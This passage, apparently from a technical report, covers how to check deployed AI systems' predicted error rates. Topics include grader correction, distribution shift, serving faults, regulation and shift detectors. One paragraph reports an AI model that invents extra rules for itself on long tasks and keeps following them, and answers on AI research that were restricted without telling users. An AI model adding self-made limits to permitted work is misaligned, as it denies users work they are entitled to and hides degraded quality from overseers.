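Let $p$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of true failures that the grader flags, and $b$ the share of successes that it flags by mistake. The flagged share $f$ is made up of the failures it catches and the successes it wrongly flags:

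$$f=ps+(1-p)b.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{f-b}{s-b}.$$

Suppose an automated grader replaces the human reviewers of the image-reading system. It flags 90% of the system's failures, 2% of its successes, and 10.4% of all outputs. The true error rate is then $(10.4-2)/(90-2)$, or about 9.5%, which is what the human reviewers found.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on $b$. If the grader actually flagged 5% of successes, the same 10.4% would correspond to an error rate of about 6.4%, almost exactly what the developer predicted. Misjudging $b$ by three percentage points could therefore account for the whole gap between the predicted error rate and the one estimated in service.

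To estimate $b$, the operator has to run the grader on outputs that people have confirmed are correct. If it flags 10 out of 500, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.7%. The corrected error rate could then be from 7.8% to 10.6%, even if the operator knew $s$ and $f$ exactly. With this grader, the operator could still show that errors were more common than the predicted 6.5%.

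Rare failures are much harder to measure this way. If the true error rate is 0.1%, then 100,000 outputs contain 100 failures, of which the grader catches 90. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 successes, so about 96% of its flags are false. An operator who took the flagged share as the error rate would report 2.1%, about 21 times the true rate. The correction works in principle, but it requires an extremely precise estimate of $b$. Reducing the standard error of $b$ to 0.02 percentage points would take about 490,000 confirmed successes.

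Having people review the 2,088 flagged outputs takes far less work. If they identify the 90 real failures correctly, the value of $b$ no longer matters. The operator still needs to know $s$ to allow for the ten failures that the grader missed, and estimating $s$ requires many known failures. Operators often create these deliberately, but a grader may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

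A grader's accuracy may also vary between conditions. Suppose it flags 90% of failures in good light but only 60% in poor light, perhaps because the image is harder for the grader to assess too. If the true error rate in poor light is 20%, the grader would flag about 13.6% of the outputs produced in poor light. Applying the correction with $s$ = 90% would then give an estimated error rate of 13.2%, and the developer's correct prediction of 20% would look much too pessimistic. Operators therefore need to measure $s$ and $b$ separately in each condition, and again when the mix of cases changes.

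A model that grades its own work is especially likely to miss errors, because it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused them. Claude graded Claude's work for the Economic Index. For Claude.ai, Appel and colleagues compared its judgements with those of a human researcher on a small set of conversations in which users had given feedback. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They acknowledge that neither set fully represents real traffic, and they aimed for measures that were directionally accurate rather than exact.

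The automated grader is accurate enough to show that success falls as tasks get longer, but not to fix the point at which it reaches 50%. On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours. Because that decline is so gradual, a grading error of three percentage points could move the API's 3.5-hour figure by about an hour. The 19-hour figure for Claude.ai is less certain, because success there falls more slowly and the researchers had to extend the line to reach 50%. OpenAI's forecasts of rare failures, which a later section covers, also rely on automated graders.

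### Obstacles to keeping better records

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects explanations for why monitoring falls short. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The workshops brought together staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

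Organisations have no trusted standard for what to measure. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others said that teams calculate their metrics differently for each use of a system. This can make a predicted envelope impossible to validate, because a developer who counts only wrong answers and an operator who also counts slow ones will disagree about how often the system fails, even if it performs exactly as predicted.

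Different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. A model's developer has the test results and predictions, while the company that puts the model into a product can see the users, the conditions and some of the outcomes. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how customers use their models unless those customers monitor the use and share what they find. Sharing can be illegal without users' consent, because activity logs may contain personal data, and it may also break privacy promises to business customers. Even an employer may lack a full count of cases, since some staff use AI services through personal accounts.

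Privacy protection often removes the detail needed to compare the predicted envelope with performance in service. Anthropic's analysis tool, for example, drops any combination, such as a country and a task, that has fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts. This makes it harder to identify individuals, but it also removes the rare conditions, for which the envelope usually has the least evidence. The operator could instead calculate an error rate for each condition internally and give the developer only the totals, although totals for very small groups can still reveal something about the people in them.

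Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. An unusual failure that injures one person may attract more attention than a common one that wastes an hour of a thousand people's time. A database built from news reports can show that a kind of failure is possible, and perhaps prompt a developer to test for it, but it can't provide an error rate.

The NIST report describes what practitioners and researchers regard as obstacles, but it doesn't measure how many organisations face each one or how hard each would be to remove. Agreeing on a definition of failure before release looks easy, whereas getting a label for every medical prediction may be impossible.

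### What regulations require

Regulations could require operators to keep these records, but no one can calculate an error rate from accident reports without also counting the uneventful cases.

The United Nations rules for automated driving systems give monitoring in service a large role. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the record of a March meeting at which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on performance, and vehicles must carry a system that stores safety-relevant data.

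There are two sets of UN rules, and neither takes effect everywhere automatically. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object to it. It will fail if more than a fifth of them do, and it can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country in that agreement would begin its own process for adopting all or part of it.

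Through continuous monitoring, a manufacturer can know how far its vehicles drove in particular conditions, such as in rain, at night or on motorways. That distance is the denominator of an occurrence rate. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs describes the monitoring in terms of "reportable occurrences", which are the numerator. If a manufacturer reports three serious occurrences in fog, a regulator also needs the distance driven in fog to compare them with the safety case. How useful the rules are for validating an envelope will therefore depend on whether reports include that distance. The manufacturer will have it anyway, and could make the comparison itself.

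The United States requires companies to report incidents involving automated vehicles and some driver-assistance systems. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to continue this requirement for three more years, with less work for companies. Incident reports can reveal a dangerous condition that a developer left out of its tests, but an analyst would need mileage data from another source to work out how often failures occur in that condition.

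Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring the data needed for a comparison. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. The data can come from the organisations that use the system. Under Article 13, the provider's instructions must also state the accuracy found in testing and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which together give a rough envelope. A provider could satisfy both articles by publishing an error rate for each condition and then checking it in service. But Article 72 doesn't prescribe a count of cases or a list of conditions, which leaves much to each provider's monitoring plan. Article 73 separately requires providers to report serious incidents, but not the total number of cases, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

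The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that amendments had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

For medical devices in the United States, the binding national requirement again mainly covers incidents. Manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause them if they happened again. When an AI system misses a tumour, there may never be a report, because the doctor may not discover the mistake for years or may not connect it with the software.

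Dolin and colleagues report that the FDA's guidelines for medical software emphasise continuing, statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without such a plan, and a plan doesn't guarantee useful data. Even so, the figure suggests that a hospital that wants to check a developer's predictions will often have to record outcomes and conditions itself. Dolin and colleagues add that clinicians' current checks tend to be manual, occasional and based on averages, which can hide a decline in one group of patients.

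## Why a single observed error rate cannot test the envelope

Reviewers found errors in 9.5% of the image-reading system's outputs, while the developer had predicted 6.5%. Let $q$ be the share of service images taken in poor light, $g$ the true error rate in good light and $p$ the true error rate in poor light. The reviewers' result gives one equation with three unknowns:

$$(1-q)\,g+q\,p=9.5\%.$$

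### Two readings of 9.5%

If the predicted error rates are right, $g$ is 5% and $p$ is 20%, so $q$ must be 30%. In that case the envelope is correct, and the share of images in poor light is three times what the developer expected. If that share is 10%, as expected, and the poor-light prediction is right, then $g$ must be about 8.3%, and the envelope is wrong about good light. Other combinations of $g$, $p$ and $q$ also fit the observed rate.

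| Share in poor light | Error rate in good light | Error rate in poor light | Overall error rate | The envelope is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 9.5% | correct |
| 10% | 8.3% | 20% | 9.5% | wrong about good light |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | wrong about poor light |
| 20% | 6% | 23.5% | 9.5% | slightly wrong about both |

The right response depends on which row is true. In the first case, the customer should buy lamps, and retraining the system for good light would waste money. In the third case, a customer who tolerates an error rate of up to 25% should stop using the system in poor light.

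Reviewing 100,000 outputs would make the 9.5% very precise, but all four rows would still fit it. In statistical terms, the separate error rates are not identifiable from the average, which means that no amount of the same kind of data would determine them under the stated assumptions. Splitting the results by month adds an equation for each month, but it also adds an unknown, that month's share of poor light.

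Error rates from different months become useful if the operator can learn from another source what share of each month's images were taken in poor light. Suppose the images are taken outdoors, and the operator works out from timestamps and sunset times that 10% of June's images and 40% of December's were taken in poor light. If the error rates were 6.5% in June and 11% in December, the two equations have a single solution, $g$ = 5% and $p$ = 20%, which matches the developer's predictions. The calculation assumes that neither $g$ nor $p$ changed between June and December.

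An average can still refute some envelopes. If the envelope is correct and the mix is unknown, the average could be anywhere from 5% (every image in good light) to 20% (every image in poor light). An average of 3% or 25% would show that at least one of the two predictions is wrong for current service. The range always runs from the lowest predicted rate to the highest. If the developer added near darkness as a third condition, with a predicted error rate of 60%, any average from 5% to 60% would fit. The extra detail would help customers decide where to use the system but make the envelope harder to refute with an average. An operator who can set limits on the mix can narrow the range, as a later section explains.

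### Agreement that hides a failure

Suppose instead that the reviewers find errors in exactly 6.5% of outputs. The developer may take this as confirmation, but if poor light has fallen to 5% of cases while its error rate has risen to 35%, the average is

$$0.95\times5\%+0.05\times35\%=6.5\%.$$

A single ordinary cause can produce this coincidence. Suppose half of the poor-light images in the tests were dim, with an error rate of 5%, and half were very dark, with an error rate of 35%, which together gave the predicted 20%. Customers then install lamps that make the dim scenes well lit but do nothing for the very dark ones. The error rate on the formerly dim images is still 5%, but they now count as good light. No image has become harder or easier, so the average stays the same, but "poor light" now contains only very dark images.

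The predicted error rate of 20% is now far too low for poor light, and a customer who tolerates 25% there should remove poor light from the envelope. An operator who watched only the average error rate would have no reason to check the rate in poor light. If very dark images like these later made up 30% of a new customer's cases, the developer would forecast an average error rate of 9.5%, but the actual rate would be 14%.

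### Service inputs without verified answers

Recording the light would settle the running example, because the reviewers already have verified answers. Many operators, by contrast, keep every input but have no labels.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) assumed complete knowledge of the test distribution, including the correct answers, and of the distribution of service inputs. Even this knowledge, which is more than any real operator has, does not determine accuracy in service without an assumption about the kind of shift.

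Two hypothetical cases are enough to prove this. Suppose the image-reading system classifies machine parts as sound or cracked. Of 10,000 images in service, 300 show a faint line, and the system classifies those parts as sound. In the first case, the lines are harmless scratches, as they were in the tests. The system is right about all 300 parts and makes 650 errors on other images, so its error rate is 6.5%. In the second case, a supplier has changed the alloy, and the same faint lines are cracks. The system makes the same 650 errors and is also wrong about the 300 parts, so its error rate is 9.5%.

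The images and the test data are identical in the two worlds. The system's outputs and its confidence in them depend only on the images, so they are identical too. Any method that estimates the error rate from these materials must therefore give the same number in both worlds. An estimate of 6.5% would be wrong in the world with the new alloy, and an estimate of 8% would be wrong in both. In general, if the worlds differ on a share $m$ of the inputs, and the system is right about all of those in one world and wrong about all of them in the other, any estimate must miss by at least $m/2$ in one of the worlds. More unlabelled images would not reduce this error, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

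Garg and colleagues also show that an operator can determine the accuracy of any classifier if, and only if, the assumptions and data together determine how likely each answer is for every input. An operator who knows those probabilities can calculate how often a classifier will be right. To see why the reverse holds, suppose a method could find any classifier's accuracy without labels. An operator could apply it to two classifiers that differ only on the faint-line images, where one always answers "sound" and the other always answers "cracked". The more accurate one would be giving the more common answer for those images. Finding the accuracy of any classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

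The result concerns classifiers in general. A particular system can have the same error rate with different patterns of correct answers, for example if 300 parts that looked sound are cracked and 300 that looked cracked are sound. But the operator would need a reason to expect the errors to cancel.

### Assumptions that make the error rate identifiable

Covariate shift and label shift are both strong enough assumptions to make the error rate in service identifiable. Under covariate shift, only the frequency of inputs changes, so an analyst can weight each test case by how many times more common its input is in service than in the tests, and calculate the weighted error rate. This works only if every kind of service input also appeared in the tests. Under label shift, the analyst infers from the service inputs how common each outcome has become and weights the test cases by outcome instead.

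The same data can fit both assumptions, and the two can imply very different error rates. For example, 80% of people with a certain infection cough, as do 10% of healthy people. In a clinic's test data, 1% of visitors were infected and 10.7% coughed. A classifier that calls everyone healthy misclassified 1% of them. In service, 24% of visitors cough.

Under label shift, the infection has spread to 20% of visitors, since 80% of them and 10% of the rest cough, which makes 24% of all visitors. The classifier is now wrong about 20% of visitors. But the increase in coughing could also be covariate shift, in which people who cough became more likely to visit the clinic. A visitor who coughs then still has about a 7.5% chance of being infected, as in the test data. In that case only about 2% of visitors are infected, and the classifier is wrong about 2%. Garg and colleagues give a similar example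 with two overlapping bell curves and prove that the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every classifier.

Service inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of visitors who cough must be between 10%, if nobody is infected, and 80%, if everybody is, so a share of 5% would rule it out. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it allows the familiar inputs to occur in any proportions. When the share is 24%, both assumptions fit, and the analyst needs either outside knowledge, such as whether other clinics report an epidemic, or a few labels. If the clinic tested 50 randomly chosen visitors, it would expect one infection under covariate shift and ten under label shift.

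The 9.5% presents the same difficulty, since explaining it entirely by darker images assumes covariate shift. That assumption can fail without any sign in the images, because the alloy affects the correct answer and nobody recorded it.

The same paper proposes an estimator based on the system's confidence, which a later section covers, and states that this estimator must also fail under some shifts.

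Some shifts are easier to resolve than these examples suggest. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) points out that many models perform well on data quite unlike their training data, which worst-case theory does little to explain. The paper studies how to build a classifier for new conditions, assuming that some feature of the input determines the best answer in both the old and new data and makes the new cases resemble the old ones.

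Suppose an engineer knows that either the length or the colour of a part reveals whether it is cracked, but not which. If cracked and sound parts in the tests have the same range of colours, the test data show that length is the right feature. If both features work in the tests, but parts in service have entirely new colours and familiar lengths, the unlabelled images are enough to choose length. But if every cracked part in the tests was long and dark and every sound one was short and pale, while parts in service are long and pale or short and dark, judging by length and judging by colour give opposite results for every part, and the unlabelled images can't show which is right. The engineer then needs labels, but only a few, because the initial assumption leaves only two possibilities.

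### Longer lists of answers do not avoid the problem

When a cautious system is unsure, it can return a list of plausible answers, called a prediction set. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list includes the correct answer. A developer can lengthen the lists to try to allow for an unknown shift, but *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without labels from service, there is no general way to know how long they need to be.

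They require the coverage target to hold for each correct answer separately, because an average can hide very low coverage of a rare class. If 95% of parts are sound and 5% are cracked, average coverage will be 90% when the lists include "sound" for 94% of the sound parts but "cracked" for only 14% of the cracked ones.

Their proof also uses two worlds. The system scores each possible answer by how badly it fits the image, and lists the answers that score below a threshold. Parts with an obvious crack get a low score for "cracked", and parts with a faint line get a high one. A low threshold is enough if only the obvious cracks are real, but if the faint lines are also cracks, the threshold must be higher or the lists for those parts will leave out the correct answer. The operator sees the same images in both worlds, so to be safe in both, the operator has to include "cracked" on many lists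 for faint-line parts, which makes those lists needlessly long if the lines are only scratches. Listing every possible answer for every part would always meet the target but be useless to an inspector.

Han and colleagues emphasise that this result applies only to unrestricted shifts. Assuming covariate shift, label shift or a limit on the size of the shift can restore a guarantee by ruling out one of the worlds. In a controlled check with pure label shift, thresholds set separately for each class on the test data kept coverage close to its target. On real shifts in action-recognition and image data, such thresholds sometimes helped and sometimes failed, and coverage could be good on average but fail severely in individual classes. The impossibility therefore matters in practice, although those experiments can't show how often it would affect a released product.

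### Faults in the serving system

The light and the alloy are conditions of the cases the system receives. Unmeasured conditions can also arise in the hardware and software that run a model, so that the same model gives a worse answer to the same request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

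On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. A third fault was in a compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's chips. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing among probable next tokens (words or parts of words), and the compiler sometimes excluded the most probable one. This happened only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. It could also depend on whether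 engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Users noticed the degradation before Anthropic's tests detected it. According to the company, its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not indicate a single cause.

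Averaging makes a fault like the misrouting very hard to find. Anthropic published the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were, so suppose the error rate was 10% on the right servers and 20% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise from 10% to 10.08%. For that increase to be twice its standard error, reviewers would need to grade about 1.1 million requests from before the fault began and as many from after. In the worst hour the overall rate would be 11.6%, and about 3,000 requests from each period would be enough. If Anthropic had recorded which kind of server handled each graded request, 100 requests from each kind would have been enough at any time.

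Some users fared much worse than average. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The fault was rare elsewhere, with the misrouted share peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service, and neither of the other two faults affected outside platforms. Comparing answers to the same prompts on different platforms might therefore have pointed to the serving system as the cause.

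Whether the episode refutes an envelope depends on what the developer predicted. A forecast for the model as it ran in the tests could have been correct throughout, even though a forecast for the service, which is what customers care about, was wrong for the affected requests. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which should help reduce the differences between the service and the tested model.

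### Later cases

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming assistant, that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a token-selection bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But users had also begun connecting Codex to more outside tools, and more sessions were long enough to need compaction, in which the model replaces a conversation with a summary when it runs out of room. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. Some error rates had risen and harder cases had become more common, so both readings of a disappointing average were partly true. The team did not publish an estimate of how much each contributed.

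Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces another episode, in the spring of 2026, to three changes in the company's products. Customers who used the model directly through the API were unaffected. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and restored it on 7 April after users objected. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write more briefly reduced the quality of the model's code.

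The tests missed conditions that were common in use. Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public (InfoQ, 2026). According to Anthropic, an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested public builds. Weeks of testing had revealed no harm from the instruction to be brief, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

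Sometimes the developer knows about a condition that users can't see. *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately restricted Claude Fable 5's answers to some questions about language-model research after its launch in June, without telling the people who asked. Anthropic withdrew the restrictions two days later. An outside evaluator who found poor answers on that subject could have concluded that the model was weak at it. An Anthropic executive attributed other complaints to the model's habit, during long tasks, of inventing extra rules for itself and following them after they stop being useful. An outside evaluator might struggle to tell these two causes apart.

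OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* reports that safety measures rerouted some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, and that for a time only an early test version of OpenAI's command-line program notified users when this happened. An error rate calculated from the other programs' logs could therefore combine results from more than one model.

Sending the same questions through the live service every day partly solves this problem. The mix of questions is fixed, so a lasting fall in the score can't come from harder requests. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that runs the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 each day through Claude Code, alongside a control model. On 24 October 2026, a departing member of the Claude Code team asked online whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". The tracker's results had shown no change up to the day before,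 but there was no reading yet for the period that included his post. LiveNerf also fixes the reasoning effort, so it would have missed the March change to the default effort.

An operator could do the same for the image-reading system by submitting 400 stored photographs every week, half in good light and half in poor. A server fault would lower the score if it affected enough of the photographs, but dirt on the customers' lenses would not, because the stored photographs were taken before the lenses got dirty.

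## Detecting inputs that differ from the test data

Nobody recorded the lighting in customers' images, but it may be visible in the images. An operator can compare service inputs with test inputs in two ways, neither of which needs verified answers. A detector scores one input at a time, so the operator can send an unfamiliar image to a person before anyone relies on the system's answer. A two-sample test compares a batch of service inputs with a batch of test inputs to find out whether the mix of inputs has changed. A single dark photograph can't establish that, because a tenth of the test images were dark too.

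### Scores for a single input

A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence, and the simplest detector flags any input for which it is low. The conversion loses information, because only the differences between raw scores affect the result. If the raw scores for "sound" and "cracked" are 6 and 2, the confidence is 98%, and it is also 98% if they are 2 and −2. The energy score keeps their overall size:

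$$E=-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The energy is about −6 for the larger pair of scores and about −2 for the smaller pair, 2 and −2. Developers expect unfamiliar inputs to have higher energy, so an energy detector might flag the image with the smaller scores even though the classifier is equally confident about both images.

Other detectors use the classifier's features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before it chooses an answer. The developer calculates the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images for each answer $c$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features normally vary. For a new image with features $h$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average is

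$$D^2=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The matrix scales each difference by how much the features normally vary. When the features vary independently, a feature 5 units from its average adds 25 to the total if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if its standard deviation is 10.

The developer also has to decide how high a score must be before the detector flags an input. A common method uses only familiar data. The developer scores, for example, 1,000 familiar images that were not used in training and sets the threshold so that 50 of them exceed it. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar images by mistake. If unfamiliar images are rare, most of its flags will be false, just as most of the automated grader's flags are false when failures are rare.

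### Measures of a detector's performance

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the ranking score used earlier for predictors of success, is here the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but an operator has to use one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Finding that threshold requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

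Many papers report FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. It is easy to misread because these papers count familiar inputs as the "positives". An FPR@95 of 65% means that the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and catches only 35% of unfamiliar ones.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests current detectors on a very hard benchmark of 655 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 655 belong to none of the categories, although the original labellers put each of them in one. For example, they labelled a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, as an "electric ray". With the most accurate classifier in the study, the best of 21 detectors missed 1.2% of the images in a collection of plants, 16.9% in a recent benchmark called NINCO, and 65% of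 the 655.

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers picked the best one for each collection after seeing the results. The best detector varied between collections, and an operator has to choose one in advance. But the 655 photographs are probably harder than most unfamiliar inputs in service, since people had already mistaken all of them for something familiar.

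The benchmark also shows that AUROC can be a poor guide to how many unfamiliar images a detector will miss at a given threshold. The best AUROC was 0.84 on the 655 photographs and 0.83 on an older collection, IN1k-OOD. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best detector missed 65% of the unfamiliar images in the first collection and 48% in the second.

### Comparing two batches

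A kernel two-sample test uses a function $k$, called a kernel, that measures how similar two inputs are. It compares the average similarity within each batch with the average similarity between batches. If $x$ and $x'$ are test inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are service inputs, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where each bar stands for an average over pairs.

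Suppose the kernel is 1 when two images have the same lighting and 0 when they don't. If 10% of test images are dark, two random test images match with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. If 30% of service images are dark, two service images match with probability 0.58, and a test image matches a service image with probability 0.66. The discrepancy is $0.82+0.58-2\times0.66=0.08$, whereas identical mixes would give 0. In practice, nobody has to record the lighting, because the kernel measures the similarity of pixels or features on a continuous scale.

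Two batches from the same source also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the analyst pools the images, randomly splits them into two new batches, and recalculates the discrepancy, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Alternatively, the analyst can train a classifier to tell test images from service images and try it on unseen images, half from each source. If the two sources are the same, it will be right about half the time. In the example, a classifier that uses only the light does best by labeling every dark image "service" and every bright one "test". This is right for 90% of test images and 30% of service images, or 60% overall. With 400 unseen images, that result is about four standard errors above 50%.

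An operator who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for robots that limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole period of use. Each time a new case arrives, a classifier compares it with an old one and guesses which is newer. A running score starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by about 1.46 after a correct guess and 0.54 after a wrong one. The program raises an alert if the score reaches 100, which can happen after as few as 13 correct guesses in a row. If nothing has changed, each guess has a 50% chance of being right and the score stays at 1 on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

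In tests that included a simulated aircraft using a camera to taxi, this method detected gradual changes up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method. But Luo and colleagues guarantee only its false-alarm rate. They point out that no test can guarantee detecting a shift by a certain time, because the distributions before and after the shift can be almost identical.

This method could miss even the change in light. A classifier that compares pairs by their light alone is right 60% of the time, but with these multipliers the score tends to shrink unless the classifier is right more than 62% of the time, so in most cases there would never be an alert. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 have the same 1% guarantee and would typically raise an alert after about 230 pairs. The choice of multipliers therefore depends on how large a shift the operator wants to catch.

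Large batches create the opposite problem, because they make even shifts that barely affect the error rate easy to detect. With 100,000 images in each batch, an analyst who could measure the light would easily detect a rise in the share of dark images from 10% to 10.5%. At the predicted error rates, that rise would increase the overall error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Estimating the mix from a detector

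A two-sample test can show that the mix of images has changed, but not necessarily that 30% of service images are dark. A detector for one specific condition can provide that figure. The developer knows the lighting in every test image, so can train a second classifier on those images to recognise poor light. A general novelty score might not work, because the tests already included dark images.

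Suppose that this detector flags 95% of poor-light images and 5% of good-light ones, and that it flags 32% of all images in service. The correction for an imperfect grader applies here too, and gives a poor-light share of

$$\frac{32-5}{95-5}=30\%.$$

With that mix, the predicted error rates fully account for the 9.5% that the reviewers found. If the detector had flagged 14% of images, the poor-light share would have been 10% and the forecast 6.5%, so at least one of the predicted rates would have been wrong. With an estimate of the mix, the observed average can therefore show that the envelope is wrong. A match doesn't confirm the separate rates, because errors in them can still cancel.

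The calculation works only if the detector still catches 95% of poor-light images and wrongly flags 5% of good-light ones in service. Suppose the dark images in service are also misty, and the detector catches only 60% of them. It then flags 21.5% of images, and the correction gives a poor-light share of about 18%. The forecast error rate is then about 7.8%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the envelope had failed.

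A change in the detector's false alarm rate can hide a real failure. If a new camera makes the detector flag 25% of good-light images, it will flag 32% of all images when only 10% are dark. The operator would attribute the 9.5% to poor light, although the system was making more errors than predicted for the expected mix.

A weak detector also makes the estimate more sensitive to error. If it catches 35% of dark images and wrongly flags 5% of bright ones, each percentage point of error in the flagged share changes the estimated share of dark images by 3.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for a detector that catches 95% and wrongly flags the same 5%.

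The operator can check the detector by having someone look at a random sample of service images and record the kind of light in each, which takes much less work than verifying the system's answers. A sample of 300 images would be enough on its own to estimate the mix of lighting to within about five percentage points, and it would show roughly how often the detector was right about each kind of light. This works because people can see the light in a photograph, but nobody could tell the new alloy from the old one by looking at the images.

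### Estimating accuracy with a binary tree

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating accuracy from a detector's output. The method uses a binary tree that first separates familiar inputs from shifted ones, then separates correct answers from wrong ones within each group. The developer measures accuracy beforehand on familiar data and on a calibration set of shifted data. The operator then uses the correction described above to estimate the share of inputs that are shifted. The overall estimate is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the estimated shares of familiar and shifted inputs.

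The researchers tested the method on five sets of images. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of shifted images the detector flags and the share of familiar images it passes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Images | What changes | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images | Balanced accuracy of the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCT, from wildlife cameras | Camera | 91% | 31% | 89% |
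| NICO++ | Setting, such as grass or water | 94% | 24–27% | 90% |
| Office-31 | Type of camera | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home | Type of picture, such as clip art | 40% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Polyps, from colonoscopies | Hospital and equipment | 87% | 33–74% | 75% |

If 40% of the wildlife images were shifted, the tree would give an estimated accuracy of about 67%, while an ordinary test score would still be 91%. Across the five sets, the estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. The method was usually no better than assuming unchanged accuracy when shifts were rare, but its error was often a tenth or less of that assumption's error when shifts were common.

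The researchers simulated all of the service data by mixing familiar and shifted images in chosen proportions. In the main experiments, each batch contained only one kind of image. Errors were much larger when they mixed the two kinds within a batch. For batches of more than one image, the method also estimates the share of batches that reach a minimum accuracy, which isn't the same as the share of images the system gets right.

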